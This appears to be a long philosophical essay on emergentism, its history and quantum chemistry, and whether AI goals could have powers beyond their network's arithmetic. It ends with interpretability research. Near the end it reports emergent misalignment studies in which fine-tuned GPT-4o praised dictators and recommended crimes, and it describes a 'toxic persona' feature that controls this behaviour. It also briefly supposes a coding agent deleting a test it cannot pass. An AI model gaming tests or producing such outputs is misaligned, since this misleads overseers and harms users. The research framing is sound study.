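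The closest attempt so far is a simulation of JCVI-syn3A, a bacterium that researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute stripped down to 493 genes. Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*, simulated its whole life cycle in three dimensions, including DNA replication, metabolism, growth and division. Yates (2026), in *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides*, reports that simulating one 105-minute cycle took six days of computing, and that the length of the simulated cycle was on average within two minutes of the real one.

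The simulation tracks molecules that move about and react at given rates, rather than starting from Schrödinger's equation or individual atoms. *Kinetic Modeling of the Genetic Information Processes in a Minimal Cell* (Thornburg, Melo and colleagues, 2019), which describes an earlier model of the same cell's gene expression, took its rates from published experiments and its protein numbers from measurements on the cell. In the 2026 model, the cell grows as lipids and proteins enter its membrane, but microscope images of real cells constrain how it grows. Given these inputs, the model calculates how processes affect one another. The speed of DNA copying, for example, depends on how fast the simulated metabolism supplies the building blocks. Thornburg and colleagues report that the model reproduces the cell's doubling time, the number of ribosomes (the cell's protein factories), the lifetimes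 of its RNA messages and how much individual cells differ.

By Broad's standard, some of these inputs are legitimate, such as a reaction rate measured in a test tube, but protein counts and images from the living bacterium are less clearly so. A protein count is like a list of a clock's parts, a fair starting point for a prediction, but images of how the cell grows already contain some of the behaviour the model is supposed to predict. Yates also says that the researchers repeatedly tested the simulation against experiments and refined it, and that two of the measurements both guided and validated it. If a vital force sped up the real cell a little, this process could hide its effect in the adjusted numbers. The two-minute agreement is therefore good evidence against a force that dominates the cell's behaviour, but weak evidence against a small one.

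Much about the bacterium is also unknown. *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell* notes that when the bacterium's immediate predecessor was reported, nobody could assign a specific function to 149 of its genes, about 31 per cent, or even a broad category to 79 of those. Biologists are still working out what pulls the two copies of the chromosome apart, according to *Chromosome segregation in a minimal bacterial cell driven by SMC protein complexes*. The candidates are protein machines that reel in loops of DNA, the tendency of crowded chains to separate, and the positions of the ribosomes. Researchers disagree about how much each contributes, but all three are ordinary physics and chemistry.

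A simulation based on the forces between particles would be a more direct test. In *Molecular dynamics simulation of an entire cell*, Stevens, Grünewald and colleagues (2023) assembled a model of the whole bacterium in which each bead represents a few atoms, and called it a step towards simulating how the cell changes over time. *Compartment‐guided assembly of large‐scale molecular models with Bentopy* describes a later model, half the diameter of the real cell, with 7,193 proteins in measured proportions. Models of this kind typically advance about 20 femtoseconds per step, so simulating one 105-minute life cycle would take about 3 × 10¹⁷ steps.

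## Is quantum mechanics the reason the movement declined?

The emergentists could have been wrong about chemistry and still have lost their following for some other reason. Much of the evidence against them came too late to explain the decline. Watson and Crick published their model of DNA in 1953, but the movement had died out by the mid-1930s, according to Jeffrey Goldstein's introduction to a reprint of Stephen Pepper's article against emergence. John Michael's *Emergence – still trendy after all these years* also dates the movement's end to the 1930s. The quantum theory of the chemical bond began in 1927, early enough to have contributed to the decline.

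### A coincidence of dates

McLaughlin thinks it is "no coincidence" that the last major emergentist book, Broad's, appeared in 1925, just before the new quantum theory. By about 1928, Heisenberg, Schrödinger and Dirac had each worked out a version of the theory. McLaughlin says the theory's influence took a little time to reach biology, and then emergentism declined quickly. He holds that scientific advances, not philosophical criticism, ended the movement, and that as far as he can tell it rested on no philosophical mistake.

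The dates alone are weak evidence that quantum mechanics caused the decline. The tradition had already gone 45 years without a major book, from 1875 to 1920, though nobody had refuted it. In 1925 Morgan was 73 and Alexander 66. Another long gap would not have been surprising even without quantum mechanics.

McLaughlin also names no emergentist who gave up the view because of quantum mechanics. The only authors he cites as having seen the problem are two philosophers of the 1950s, Herbert Feigl and Ernest Nagel, and he found their remarks when he had essentially finished his essay.

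Maxime Hilbert and Olivier Sartenaer, of the University of Namur, reject his history in *The Rise and Fall of a Myth about British Emergentism*. They argue that the movement declined because of criticism from philosophers and that quantum mechanics had nothing to do with it. The paper has been in an online archive since March 2025, listed as a preprint, and no published version or reply seems to have appeared.

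### Pepper's dilemma

Criticism of emergentism began before Broad's book came out. Hilbert and Sartenaer cite a 1924 article in the journal *Mind* that attacked Morgan's idea of emergence as incoherent. In 1926 Pepper, an American philosopher, turned the complaint into a dilemma. Scientists describe a level of nature by laws that connect variables, such as the positions and speeds of particles. Suppose that something emerges at a higher level. Goldstein sets out what Pepper thought must follow:

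1. Either the emergent thing is a new relation among the old variables, or describing it takes new variables.
2. If it is a new relation among the old variables, it only modifies relations that already held, so nothing really new has appeared.
3. If it takes new variables, some function connects them with the old ones, or none does.
4. If a function connects them, one can express the new variables in terms of the old, and they belong at the lower level after all.
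5. If no function connects them, they make no difference to anything that happens at the lower level, so they are idle.

Hilbert and Sartenaer describe the last possibility differently. In their view, giving up a fixed connection between an emergent and its base is a step towards treating mind and matter as separate substances, and the emergentist must choose between that and ordinary materialism. They see Kim's exclusion argument as a later version of the same dilemma.

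In the imaginary triangle of repelling particles, the extra energy W is a function of the three distances, which are ordinary lower-level variables, so Pepper would say that the triangle merely obeys a more complicated law about particles. McLaughlin's emergentist can agree, because that law would still be fundamental. The dilemma is a bigger problem for an emergent that moves nothing, such as, perhaps, the smell of ammonia.

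Goldstein objects that Pepper begs the question by assuming that rearranging old things can't produce anything really new. *The philosophical complaint against emergence* tentatively accepts that the doctrine is coherent, but argues that neither Broad nor McLaughlin has shown that emergence is a real possibility rather than merely free of contradiction.

### Critics who wanted an explanation

Other critics complained that emergents were either found everywhere or didn't exist. Hilbert and Sartenaer collect some of the emergentists' own examples. Bain pointed out that tripling the dose of a medicine doesn't make a patient recover three times as fast, and Broad pointed out that common salt is nothing like sodium or chlorine. If those cases count, emergence is so common that it hardly seems worth building a doctrine on. The more impressive cases came from life and mind, which scientists understood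 least.

Hilbert and Sartenaer think the emergentists' worst defect was that they gave no reason to believe in emergence and seemed to rule out ever finding one. Alexander called for natural piety in place of an explanation, and Morgan advised his readers to "bow the head" before emergents.

This was especially unwelcome to the logical empiricists, philosophers such as Rudolf Carnap and Carl Hempel who wanted to make philosophy scientific by analysing the language of science. They hoped to remove metaphysical claims and show that the sciences form a unified whole, whereas emergentists thought the sciences would always be partly separate. According to Hilbert and Sartenaer, anyone who openly endorsed emergentism between the 1930s and the 1960s risked mockery and a marginal career.

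Hempel and Paul Oppenheim made the most careful criticism in 1948, in an article that Bedau and Humphreys reprint in part. They argued that it makes no sense to call a property emergent without saying three things:

- **What counts as a part.** The volume of a brick wall is the sum of the volumes of its bricks, but not of its molecules.
- **Which facts about the parts a predictor may use.** One of hydrogen's properties is that it forms a transparent liquid with oxygen. Anyone who may use that fact can trivially deduce that water is transparent.
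- **Which theories the predictor has.** Chemists can predict that a solution of one form of lactic acid turns polarised light if they know the law that links this effect to a carbon atom with four different groups. Without that law, the turning is emergent.

Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that calling a phenomenon emergent indicates only "the scope of our knowledge at a given time", not a feature of the phenomenon itself. They thought believing otherwise encouraged scientists to give up. Lewes had meant something close to this when he said water would be an emergent until someone found the formula. Some scientists already used the word only for what they could not yet explain. In 1932 the psychologist Edward Tolman wrote that behaviour has emergent properties only because nobody had yet worked out how it depends on physiology.

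### Were the critics fair, and did it matter?

Some of this criticism doesn't apply to Broad. Hempel and Oppenheim pointed out that even the weight of a water molecule doesn't follow from the weights of its atoms without a law of addition, which people have to learn from experience. McLaughlin replies that Broad insisted on this too. Hilbert and Sartenaer endorse a similar objection, that the laws of motion are no easier to know without experience than the laws of chemistry. But Broad never said they were, and he contrasted the two kinds of law by how widely they apply.

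Readers can abandon a view because of an unfair criticism, so McLaughlin could be largely right that the critics found no mistake in Broad and still be wrong that they had little effect.

It is hard to establish whether the critics' arguments caused the decline. Hilbert and Sartenaer show that the critics were numerous and well known, and that the decline came at about the right time. But they quote nobody who gave up emergentism because of Pepper or Carnap, so their evidence has the same weakness as McLaughlin's. Pepper wrote early enough to have had an influence, but the logical empiricist works they cite on reduction and the unity of science date from 1935 to 1958, when the movement was already fading or gone.

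Emergentist books also kept appearing after Broad's. Hilbert and Sartenaer mention William Morton Wheeler's *Emergent Evolution and the Development of Societies* (1928), Alfred North Whitehead's *Process and Reality* (1929) and Morgan's *The Emergence of Novelty* (1933). These books are evidence against a sudden collapse in 1925, but they also suggest that Pepper's article didn't stop many people from holding the view.

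Politics played a part in some places. In the Soviet Union, philosophers around A. M. Deborin defended the emergence of new forms in nature against mechanists. The Communist Party ended the debate in January 1931, after Stalin condemned both sides in a speech. Hilbert and Sartenaer note that Nazism later made all holistic doctrines politically suspect. Neither fact explains much about the movement's decline in Britain in the early 1930s.

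### What people made of quantum theory at the time

Hilbert and Sartenaer's most important evidence is that they searched the philosophical and scientific literature of the period and found nobody who treated quantum mechanics as a serious problem for emergentism. The closest was a 1953 article that expressed a vague hope that it might become one. They did find writers who welcomed quantum mechanics.

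In September 1926, at a philosophy congress at Harvard, Wheeler, an expert on ants, listed quantum theory among the signs that scientists were coming to recognise emergence. The remark is missing from the printed proceedings but survives in a French report of the congress and in a dissertation of 1927. It can't show how anyone reacted to the quantum theory of the chemical bond, because Heitler and London had not yet produced it. The American philosopher Arthur Lovejoy also read a paper on emergence there. *The meanings of 'emergence' and its modes* (Lovejoy, 1927) gave chemical synthesis as an example, which was still reasonable then.

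In 1931, four years after the quantum theory of the bond appeared, the South African general and politician Jan Smuts spoke at the centenary meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science. He said that a part inside a whole is not the same as the part in isolation, and that an electron in an atom "is no longer a distinct electron". He had a point, since electrons in an atom or a molecule share one wavefunction. McLaughlin accepts that quantum explanations are not mechanistic in Broad's sense, and thinks the new physics left both mechanism and emergentism behind. But the shared wavefunction adds no force, so a reader could agree with Smuts and still have to give up Broad's best example.

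In 1932 the physicist Pascual Jordan went further and argued that quantum mechanics supported non-material agents such as souls and entelechies. If he was right, it supported Driesch, whose entelechy Broad had rejected. McLaughlin himself repeats a report that, for a while after proposing wave mechanics, Schrödinger encouraged Driesch to develop his vitalism.

Bohr's lecture "Light and Life", printed in 1933, was the most influential of these statements. An experimenter can make light or electrons behave like waves or like particles, but never both at once, and Bohr held that physicists need both descriptions, which he called complementary. He thought something similar holds for living things. To find out what every atom in an animal is doing, a biologist would have to interfere with the animal so much that it died. On this view, biologists have to accept the existence of life as a basic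 fact, as physicists accept the quantum.

Hilbert and Sartenaer ask how the work of a man with these opinions could have ended emergentism, but a scientist's work can have consequences that he doesn't draw. Bohr's argument concerns what anyone could measure in a living animal. It gives no reason to think that the particles in a hydrogen molecule obey anything besides the electrical law, so it doesn't affect Heitler and London's result. Bohr's argument was also a conjecture. The physicist Max Delbrück turned to biology partly because of this lecture, and the molecular biology he helped found explained heredity by ordinary chemistry.

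Bohr's opinion matters to the history, though, whether or not he was right. A philosopher who asked the most famous quantum physicist in Europe whether physics could explain life would have heard that it couldn't. Hilbert and Sartenaer don't discuss Dirac, who had said in 1929 that physicists knew the laws behind all of chemistry. Someone could consistently believe both men, and would then have dropped chemistry as an example of emergence and kept life.

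### What silence can show

Anyone who wanted to refute Broad in the 1930s or 1940s had good reason to mention the quantum theory of the bond. Hempel and Oppenheim quoted his claim that chemists must study samples of silver chloride, and answered it with Mendeleev's 1871 prediction of germanium. Their recent example of a successful prediction was the atomic bomb. Neither example involves calculating a chemical bond. Leading critics evidently didn't see quantum chemistry as the decisive argument, which is hard to explain if people had noticed it ending the movement.

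The silence is weaker evidence about people who never wrote on the subject. A student who learned in the 1930s how shared electrons hold molecules together had less reason to adopt Broad's view, and people rarely publish their reasons for not adopting a doctrine. Historians could test for this influence by comparing the examples emergentists used before and after about 1930. If water and silver chloride became rare while life and mind stayed common, quantum theory probably had an effect that nobody mentioned. If chemical examples stayed as common as before, McLaughlin's explanation would mostly fail for the 1930s.

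### Why emergentism stayed out of favour

Quantum mechanics explains emergentism's lack of a revival in the following decades better than it explains the decline itself. In 1958 Oppenheim and Hilary Putnam proposed as a working hypothesis that scientists would eventually explain every level of nature by the one below, from social groups through organisms, cells, molecules and atoms to elementary particles. Chemistry was a model for this programme, because physicists had already gone a long way towards explaining molecules by their atoms and atoms by their particles. The hostility that Hilbert and Sartenaer describe therefore came to depend partly on the scientific success that McLaughlin describes. The 1958 proposal came too late to explain a decline in the 1930s, and can only help to explain why few philosophers went back to emergentism afterwards. Bedau and Humphreys also give the belief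 that physicists had reduced large parts of chemistry as one reason why interest waned in the middle of the century.

The two philosophers McLaughlin cites fit this later date. In 1952 Nagel, discussing how much heat it takes to warm a solid, wrote that the thermal properties of solids are sums of the properties of their parts relative to quantum theory, but not relative to classical theory. Hilbert and Sartenaer dismiss the remark as anecdotal. It is a small example of what McLaughlin has in mind, a property that stopped looking emergent when physicists found a better theory, though Nagel doesn't say that this affected the movement. In 1958 Feigl called the reduction of biology to quantum theory a "risky and speculative guess", but his caution didn't extend to chemistry.

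Emergence became respectable again in the 1960s and 1970s. Hilbert and Sartenaer point out that logical empiricism was losing influence then, while nothing in quantum mechanics had changed in the emergentists' favour. This is good evidence that philosophical fashion had helped keep the subject unpopular.

Much of the emergentism that came back, however, was not Broad's. Mark Bedau, for example, dismisses strong emergence for lack of evidence and defends weak emergence, in which the parts and their laws fix everything but nobody can find out the result without following the process step by step. Hilbert and Sartenaer (2026) argue in *Once Upon a Time in Emergentism* that most modern versions don't descend from Morgan's either, because he thought the passage of time itself produces new things. If that was his main concern, a calculation of how two atoms bond would have mattered less to him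 than to Broad.

The neurophysiologist Roger Sperry, one of the few who revived the older view, wrote in 1986 that vital, mental and social forces envelop and supersede the physical ones. McLaughlin thinks this view is coherent but finds no evidence that such forces exist.

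## Could an AI system's goals have powers of their own in this sense?

Sperry's mental forces are hard to look for in a brain because nobody can record what all its cells are doing at once. An AI system is easier to search. Engineers can record every number inside it while it runs and check whether any of them shows an effect that comes from the system's goals and not from its smaller parts.

### What a goal is in an AI system

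Suppose someone asks an AI agent, a language model that can run programs and edit files, to make some software pass its tests. The agent changes a line, runs the tests, sees one fail and changes another line. An observer who treats it as having the goal of passing the tests can predict that it will keep trying. In this sense a goal is a pattern in a system's choices that an observer can use to predict further choices. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that any system whose behaviour people can usefully predict in this way, across many situations, counts as having beliefs and desires.

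A goal can also be an internal state that produces an agent's choices. Two agents might make the same choices for a month, one because of a state that favours passing tests and the other because of a state that favours correct software. The difference would show only when an agent had the chance to delete a test it couldn't pass.

In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2024) connects the two senses. He defines a desire as a representation of a state to bring about, or a ranking of such states. If a system's goals explain it well, he takes this as evidence that it has such representations or rankings, much as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive. He also reports the worry that a language model may answer different prompts inconsistently, which would suggest that it has no stable desires.

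If an AI system's goal is just a pattern in its choices, the goal can't produce those choices, because it consists of them. A goal could have powers of its own only if it were an internal state of the system.

### Four ways to read the claim

Some people suspect that mechanistic accounts will never absorb an AI system's goals. A mechanistic account explains what a system does by its components and how they interact. The suspicion could mean four different things:

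| Short name | What it says | Closest view in the older debate |
|---|---|---|
| Extra effect | The goal changes the numbers in the network beyond what its weights, inputs and arithmetic yield | McLaughlin's configurational forces |
| No deduction | Nobody could deduce the goal's effects from the components, even in theory | Broad's emergence |
| No shortcut | People can find out the goal's effects only by running the system | Bedau's weak emergence |
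| Better explanation | People understand the system better in terms of goals than in terms of components | the chemist's use of words such as "acid" |

Someone can consistently accept the last two and reject the others. Goals would have the kind of power that the British emergentists are supposed to have claimed for compounds and living bodies only if there were an extra effect.

### A network with two units

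Most current AI systems are neural networks, which turn numbers into other numbers in a series of layers. Each layer consists of units. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant called a bias, and applies a simple function f:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Here the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights, b is the bias, and a is the unit's activation, which it passes to the next layer. A common choice of f leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

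Two units are enough to make something that behaves as if it had a goal. Let a network move a marker along a line, where x is the marker's position:

A = f(7 − x)

B = f(x − 7)

step = ½A − ½B

If the marker starts at 3, A is 4 and B is 0, so the marker moves 2 to the right, to 5. The next two steps take it to 6 and then 6.5. If somebody moves it to 11, A is 0 and B is 4, so the marker moves 2 to the left, to 9. Wherever it starts, it moves toward 7.

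Neither formula contains a term for the whole network or for its goal. The formula for A contains only the position, a weight of −1 and a bias of 7. An extra effect would make a unit's output differ from what its formula gives. Suppose that at position 3 unit A output 4.37 whenever it ran together with B, but 4 whenever it was tested alone. That would correspond to the triangle of particles, in which the force on each particle was 2.10 although the pair forces added up to 1.73.

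A network can still have a goal that none of its units has. Change A's bias from 7 to 9 and leave B alone. The marker then rests at 8, where A and B are both 1 and cancel. The number 8 appears in neither unit, but anyone can calculate it from the two biases, so it is a resultant. The philosopher William Wimsatt, in a chapter of the anthology by Bedau and Humphreys, gives a similar case. In the seventeenth century, Christiaan Huygens found that pendulum clocks hanging from the same beam fall into step and keep better time than either would alone. It is as if a metronome regulated each clock, but no clock contains one. Wimsatt calls this emergence, in a sense compatible with a full explanation by the parts.

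The units' effects are also not sums of the separate effects of bias and position, which would have been enough for Mill to call them heteropathic. At position 9, with its original bias of 7, A is f(7 − 9) = 0. The bias alone would give 7 and the position alone would give f(−9) = 0, which add up to 7. But a general rule gives the result, as with the telescope's two lenses, and here the rule is the same in every unit.

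Most language models use a design called the transformer, which calculates how much each earlier word should affect the current one. That calculation takes in all the words at once, so the influence of one part on another depends on third parts, as it did with the extra energy W in the triangle. This would disqualify a transformer from Broad's Pure Mechanism, but it isn't an extra effect. The formula for the calculation is in the program, and it applies just as well to a network with random weights, which has no goals.

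### The replay test

An engineer can check a real network for extra effects by replaying a run with the same weights, input and random seed. The seed matters because a language model calculates a probability for each possible next word, and the program then picks one using a random-number generator, whose output the seed fixes. If she records every activation in both runs and they match, chance played no part beyond the seed.

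Matching runs don't rule out an extra effect, because a goal that pushed the same way each time would also produce matching runs, just as the three particles in the triangle would show 2.10 every time. To test for one, the engineer runs each layer alone on another machine, using the numbers that entered it during the original run, and compares its output with the recording. If the goal belongs to the network as a whole, it is absent when one layer runs alone, so any effect it had would appear as a difference between the two outputs.

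Biochemists run a similar test when they compare a protein in a test tube with the same protein in a cell. The test is easier on a network, because taking a network apart doesn't damage it. The parts would almost certainly behave the same way alone as they do together. Large networks already run in pieces on many chips, and engineers would treat a chip that departed from the specified arithmetic as faulty. If a network's goals had powers of their own in this sense, chips would have to miscalculate in ways that favoured those goals.

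In practice, replays often don't match exactly. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. A machine that keeps only three digits adds 0.4 to 100 and gets 100, then adds another 0.4 and gets 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total of 100.8 rounds to 101. Chips that do many additions at once may do them in a different order on each run. When two words are almost equally probable, such a difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text then changes too.

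Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, stresses how far small differences can spread. Training sets a network's weights, and he cites a finding that changing a single starting weight by about one ten-billionth can affect the outcome as much as starting again from completely new random weights.

None of this is a counterexample. The differences disappear when engineers force the chip to add in a fixed order. They also occur in networks with random weights, and they don't tend to favour any goal. An extra effect would have to remain when the order is fixed and push the activations towards the goal.

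Software already has power over matter, but it acts through ordinary electrical forces. A program is stored in a chip as electric charges, and these make electrons go one way and not another. The electrons behave as the laws for simpler systems would lead a physicist to expect.

### Why this case is easier than chemistry

Physicists had to discover the law that governs electrons in molecules, and then check by calculation that it holds in one compound after another. Before training a neural network, engineers write the rule for updating its activations. Training changes the weights and biases by another rule that engineers write, but it doesn't change the first rule.

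But engineers don't choose the weights, and usually don't know what they do. Havlík calls this "creation without understanding". He quotes researchers at the AI company Anthropic, who said they understood the mathematics of a trained network exactly but not why it leads to the behaviour they see.

A brief search of recent papers on AI and emergence turned up no author who defends the extra effect. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, a critique of List, draws on a defence of downward causation, but it argues that today's AI systems lack strong free will because they have neither consciousness nor the emotions that would let them revise their ultimate goals.

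*What is emergence, after all?* (2025) rejects strong emergence on a different ground, arguing that invoking it for consciousness or social behaviour steps outside the scope of scientific method. This seems too hasty. The claim that unit A comes out at 4.37 rather than 4 is an ordinary scientific claim that anyone can test, and the problem with it is that it is almost certainly false.

### Agents that use tools

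The replay test requires more records when the system is an agent. A coding agent's next step depends on the results of its last command, and a web-searching agent's next step depends on what other people have posted. The same weights, first instruction and seed can therefore lead to different actions if a web page changes between runs. To replay a run, an engineer must also record everything the model received from outside and feed it in again at the same points.

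An agent's weights alone don't determine what it does over a day. There is still nothing for a configurational force to explain, because whatever comes back from the agent's surroundings enters the network as numbers and passes through the same layers. Wimsatt says that when a system's behaviour depends on its surroundings, an explanation that leaves them out fails, and scientists should include them. For an agent, this means including its files, its tools, and the people and other agents who send it messages. If an agent writes a plan into a file and reads it the next day, part of the state that produces its choices lies outside the network.

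### Could anyone deduce what a goal will do?

Havlík comes close to Broad's position. He argues that "in principle" there is no satisfactory way to deduce a network's general abilities from a detailed description of each neuron's activity. He also accepts that a trained network with fixed weights will, in theory, give the same output for the same input.

These two statements are hard to combine. Broad's definition of emergence lets the predictor know the parts, their arrangement, and any rule that holds in other wholes. In a network, the weights are the arrangement, and the rule is the formula for a unit. With these, Broad's archangel could calculate the output for any input. An ability is a fact about many outputs, so he could work out the network's abilities by going through the inputs. He would not have to observe the network, whereas he would have to observe silver chloride if chemistry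 were emergent.

Havlík thinks otherwise because people can follow a conventional program rule by rule but can't do this with a network. But a network is also a program, and a computer carries it out one operation at a time. People lack a way to say what the operations mean. Elsewhere Havlík hypothesizes that Bedau's weak emergence might apply to networks. That fits his evidence better, because a system's behaviour still follows from its parts even if people can understand the system only by simulating it.

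The archangel might predict every output and still not know that the network has a goal, just as the word "acid" doesn't appear in the Hamiltonian. In *Emergence and Supervenience* (1997), reprinted by Bedau and Humphreys, McLaughlin links such words to the underlying physics through functional analysis, which defines a property by its causes and effects. To be fragile, for example, is to be in some state that makes a thing shatter when struck. In glass, that state is a feature of its microscopic structure, and the laws for that structure imply that the glass will shatter, so no separate law of fragility is needed. McLaughlin likewise defines the power of reproduction, Broad's example, as having some property that enables an organism to make a near duplicate of itself.

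McLaughlin concludes that no mental property open to functional analysis is emergent. He counts a property of a whole as emergent only if a fundamental law links it to the properties of the parts, and when a property can be functionally analysed, that link follows from laws about the parts. *The Rise and Fall of a Myth about British Emergentism* rejects his history but does not dispute this claim, though it adds that one could.

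Goals fit this analysis well. A system has the goal of reaching 7 when it is in some state that makes it move towards 7 from wherever it is. In the two-unit network, the biases 7 and −7 are that state, and the arithmetic implies that they make the network move towards 7. A goal such as being helpful would be much harder to define, because the actions that count as helpful vary so much, but a long or vague definition is no reason to expect a new law of nature.

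The argument doesn't cover consciousness. McLaughlin thought that conscious properties do not seem open to functional analysis, which leaves them as the only plausible candidates for emergence. He believed they would turn out to be identical with physical properties, but called this an affirmation of faith. So if wanting something involves a feeling, his argument covers what the wanting makes a system do, but not the feeling. Whether an AI system has any such feeling is a separate question, much as the smell of ammonia was separate from its effect on the nerves.

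### Goals as shortcuts

Running a large network is plausibly the only way to find out what it will do. Bedau's standard example of such a system is the cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change by simple rules. Predicting what an agent will do in a changing environment may require simulating the environment as well.

But if a system has a goal, there is a shortcut for predicting its behaviour. In the two-unit network, each step halves the distance to 7, so a marker that started at 3 is 4/2ⁿ away after n steps. We can calculate that it will be about four millionths from 7 after 20 steps without working through them. Someone who knows only the goal can predict where the marker ends up, though not how fast it gets there. Such predictions are the main reason to talk about goals. To the extent that a system's goal lets people predict what it will bring about, its behaviour is not weakly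 emergent.

The no-shortcut claim may still hold for the details of how a system pursues its goal, such as which line of code an agent will change first, and for finding out what the goal is. Nobody gives a large network its goals by setting one bias to 7, so people may have to watch the network in many situations before they can say what its goals are.

### When goals explain better than parts

List argues that explanations by goals are sometimes better than explanations by physical detail. He asks which features of a system make a difference to what it does. His example is raising an arm to vote. If he had not intended to vote, his arm would have stayed down, and if he had intended to vote in slightly different circumstances, his arm would still have gone up. The exact state of his nerve cells does not make a difference in this way, because his arm would also have gone up if that state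 had been slightly different. List says the behavior of some AI systems may also be better explained by their goals.

The two-unit network shows what he means. If someone changes its biases to 2 and −2, the marker goes to 2. If someone changes the ½ in the step to 0.4, the marker still goes to 7, but more slowly. So the marker's destination depends on the target but not on every number in the network.

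List also thinks that a system can have real options even if its algorithm is deterministic, because a coarse description leaves open what a detailed one settles. Someone who knows only that the marker is to the left of 7 and heading there can't tell whether it will land on 5 or 6 next. His *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will* treats free will as an emergent higher-level phenomenon that deterministic laws allow. But the network already settles what the coarse description leaves open, leaving nothing for a goal to determine. Kim would say that the activations do all the causing. List can reply that a cause should be whatever makes the difference, which here is the target, though both would predict the same activations.

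*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) uses a similar idea as a test for emergence. Under this test, a system has emergent properties when a few large-scale variables are enough to predict its behaviour without the small-scale details. Fluid dynamics, for example, predicts the flow of water from quantities such as pressure, without tracking molecules. To show that a goal is emergent in this sense, researchers would have to find variables inside the network that represent the goal and predict the network's behaviour without using the individual weights and activations.

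Papers on language models often use the word "emergent" more loosely, for an ability that larger models have and smaller ones lack. Krakauer and colleagues describe a test of three-digit addition on which a model with 13 billion parameters scored 8 per cent and one with 175 billion scored 80 per cent. Such jumps may depend partly on the scoring. If a model gets each of three digits right half the time, and the errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right 12.5 per cent of the time. If it gets each digit right 90 per cent of the time, that figure rises to about 73 per cent. A sudden jump also doesn't show what changed inside the model. Krakauer and colleagues call the evidence for emergence in language models provocative but incomplete. They also doubt that "emergent" is the right word for behaviour that extensive training has in effect programmed into a network.

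Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) make the most practical version of the claim in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain what a trained network does in terms of its internal components and their interactions. They think it probably can't succeed for large models, because nobody could compress terabytes of weights into an explanation short enough to hold in mind. Meteorologists don't track single molecules, and Hendrycks and Hiscott likewise recommend starting from higher-level properties, especially patterns of activity across many neurons, which researchers can measure and change directly.

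Their language sometimes sounds like Broad's, as when they say that the whole is more than the sum of its parts. But their examples are weather, organisms and minds, and they claim only that starting from the smallest parts is intractable. A meteorologist who ignores molecules still believes that storms are made of them. Likewise, the patterns they recommend studying consist of activations, so their proposal is another way of looking inside the network.

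Hendrycks and Hiscott also warn that short explanations leave out unusual cases, where the risks often are. This applies equally to explanations by goals. For example, describing the coding agent as trying to write correct software is accurate until the agent deletes a test.

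## How much goal-directed behaviour in AI have mechanistic accounts explained?

To explain a goal mechanistically, researchers have to find the internal state that produces a system's choices, use it to predict further choices, and show that changing the state changes the behaviour. This is easy in the two-unit network that moves a marker towards 7, because the biases show the target. In networks that learned their goals in training, researchers have done parts of this in a handful of cases.

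### A target that researchers could move

An early success was *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), which studied a network with 3.5 million weights and biases that another group had trained to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When it was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner divided, three measurements, including the distance from the dividing point to the cheese, predicted the network's choice 82.4 per cent of the time. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4 per cent of the time. The network therefore behaved as if it had two goals, and the position of the cheese affected which one it followed.

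About halfway through, the network stores 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers, or 32,768 activations. Mini and colleagues found 11 grids in which high values marked the position of the cheese. They replaced these grids with the ones the network had produced in a different maze. This changed the network's most likely move at the dividing point in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese lay somewhere else in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it lay in the same place. They then raised a single activation in one grid, and the network often walked to the matching spot in the maze and ignored the real cheese.

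Mini and colleagues could not send the network to every square, and squares far from its usual path to the top right corner were harder to reach. When they aimed it at a chosen square by changing one activation, its average probability of taking each step along the direct path was about 0.65. Changing all 11 grids raised this to about 0.70, and moving the real cheese worked better still, so other parts of the network that they had not found must also track the cheese. They also did not find what sends the network to the corner.

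### Bad advice and bad characters

The goals of a language model are harder to identify, because they don't correspond to a square on a map. The best-studied case began in 2025, when Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with security holes. (Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a small, specialised set of examples.) The model then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley's group counted 20 per cent of answers as misaligned on eight selected questions and 6 per cent on a broader set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course. They called it emergent misalignment, where "emergent" means only that broad misconduct appeared after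 training on a narrow kind.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI looked for the cause inside the model. They began by showing that other bad examples have the same effect. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

They then used a sparse autoencoder. A single unit in a language model usually responds to many unrelated things, so its activation alone is hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and approximates each list of activations as a weighted sum of a few of them. Suppose a layer has just two activations, 3 and 1.2, and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0) and (1, 1). Twice the first direction plus the second gives (3, 1), and the missing 0.2 is the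 autoencoder's error. Researchers guess what a feature represents from the texts that activate it most. They can also steer the model by adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's activations while it runs.

The OpenAI autoencoder had 2.1 million features. Wang and colleagues narrowed these down in steps:

1. They ran the model on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning and picked the 1,000 features whose activation had risen most.
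2. They steered the original model with each of the 1,000 and kept the ten that most strongly produced misaligned answers without making the model incoherent.
3. They checked that steering the other way reduced misconduct in the fine-tuned models.
4. They read the texts that activated the ten features most.

The strongest feature responded to quotations from morally dubious characters and was named the "toxic persona". Several of the other features related to sarcasm. Raising the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character. The feature was more active in every misaligned model in the comparison than in any aligned one. Its activity also rose when only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, even though the test questions still showed no misconduct.

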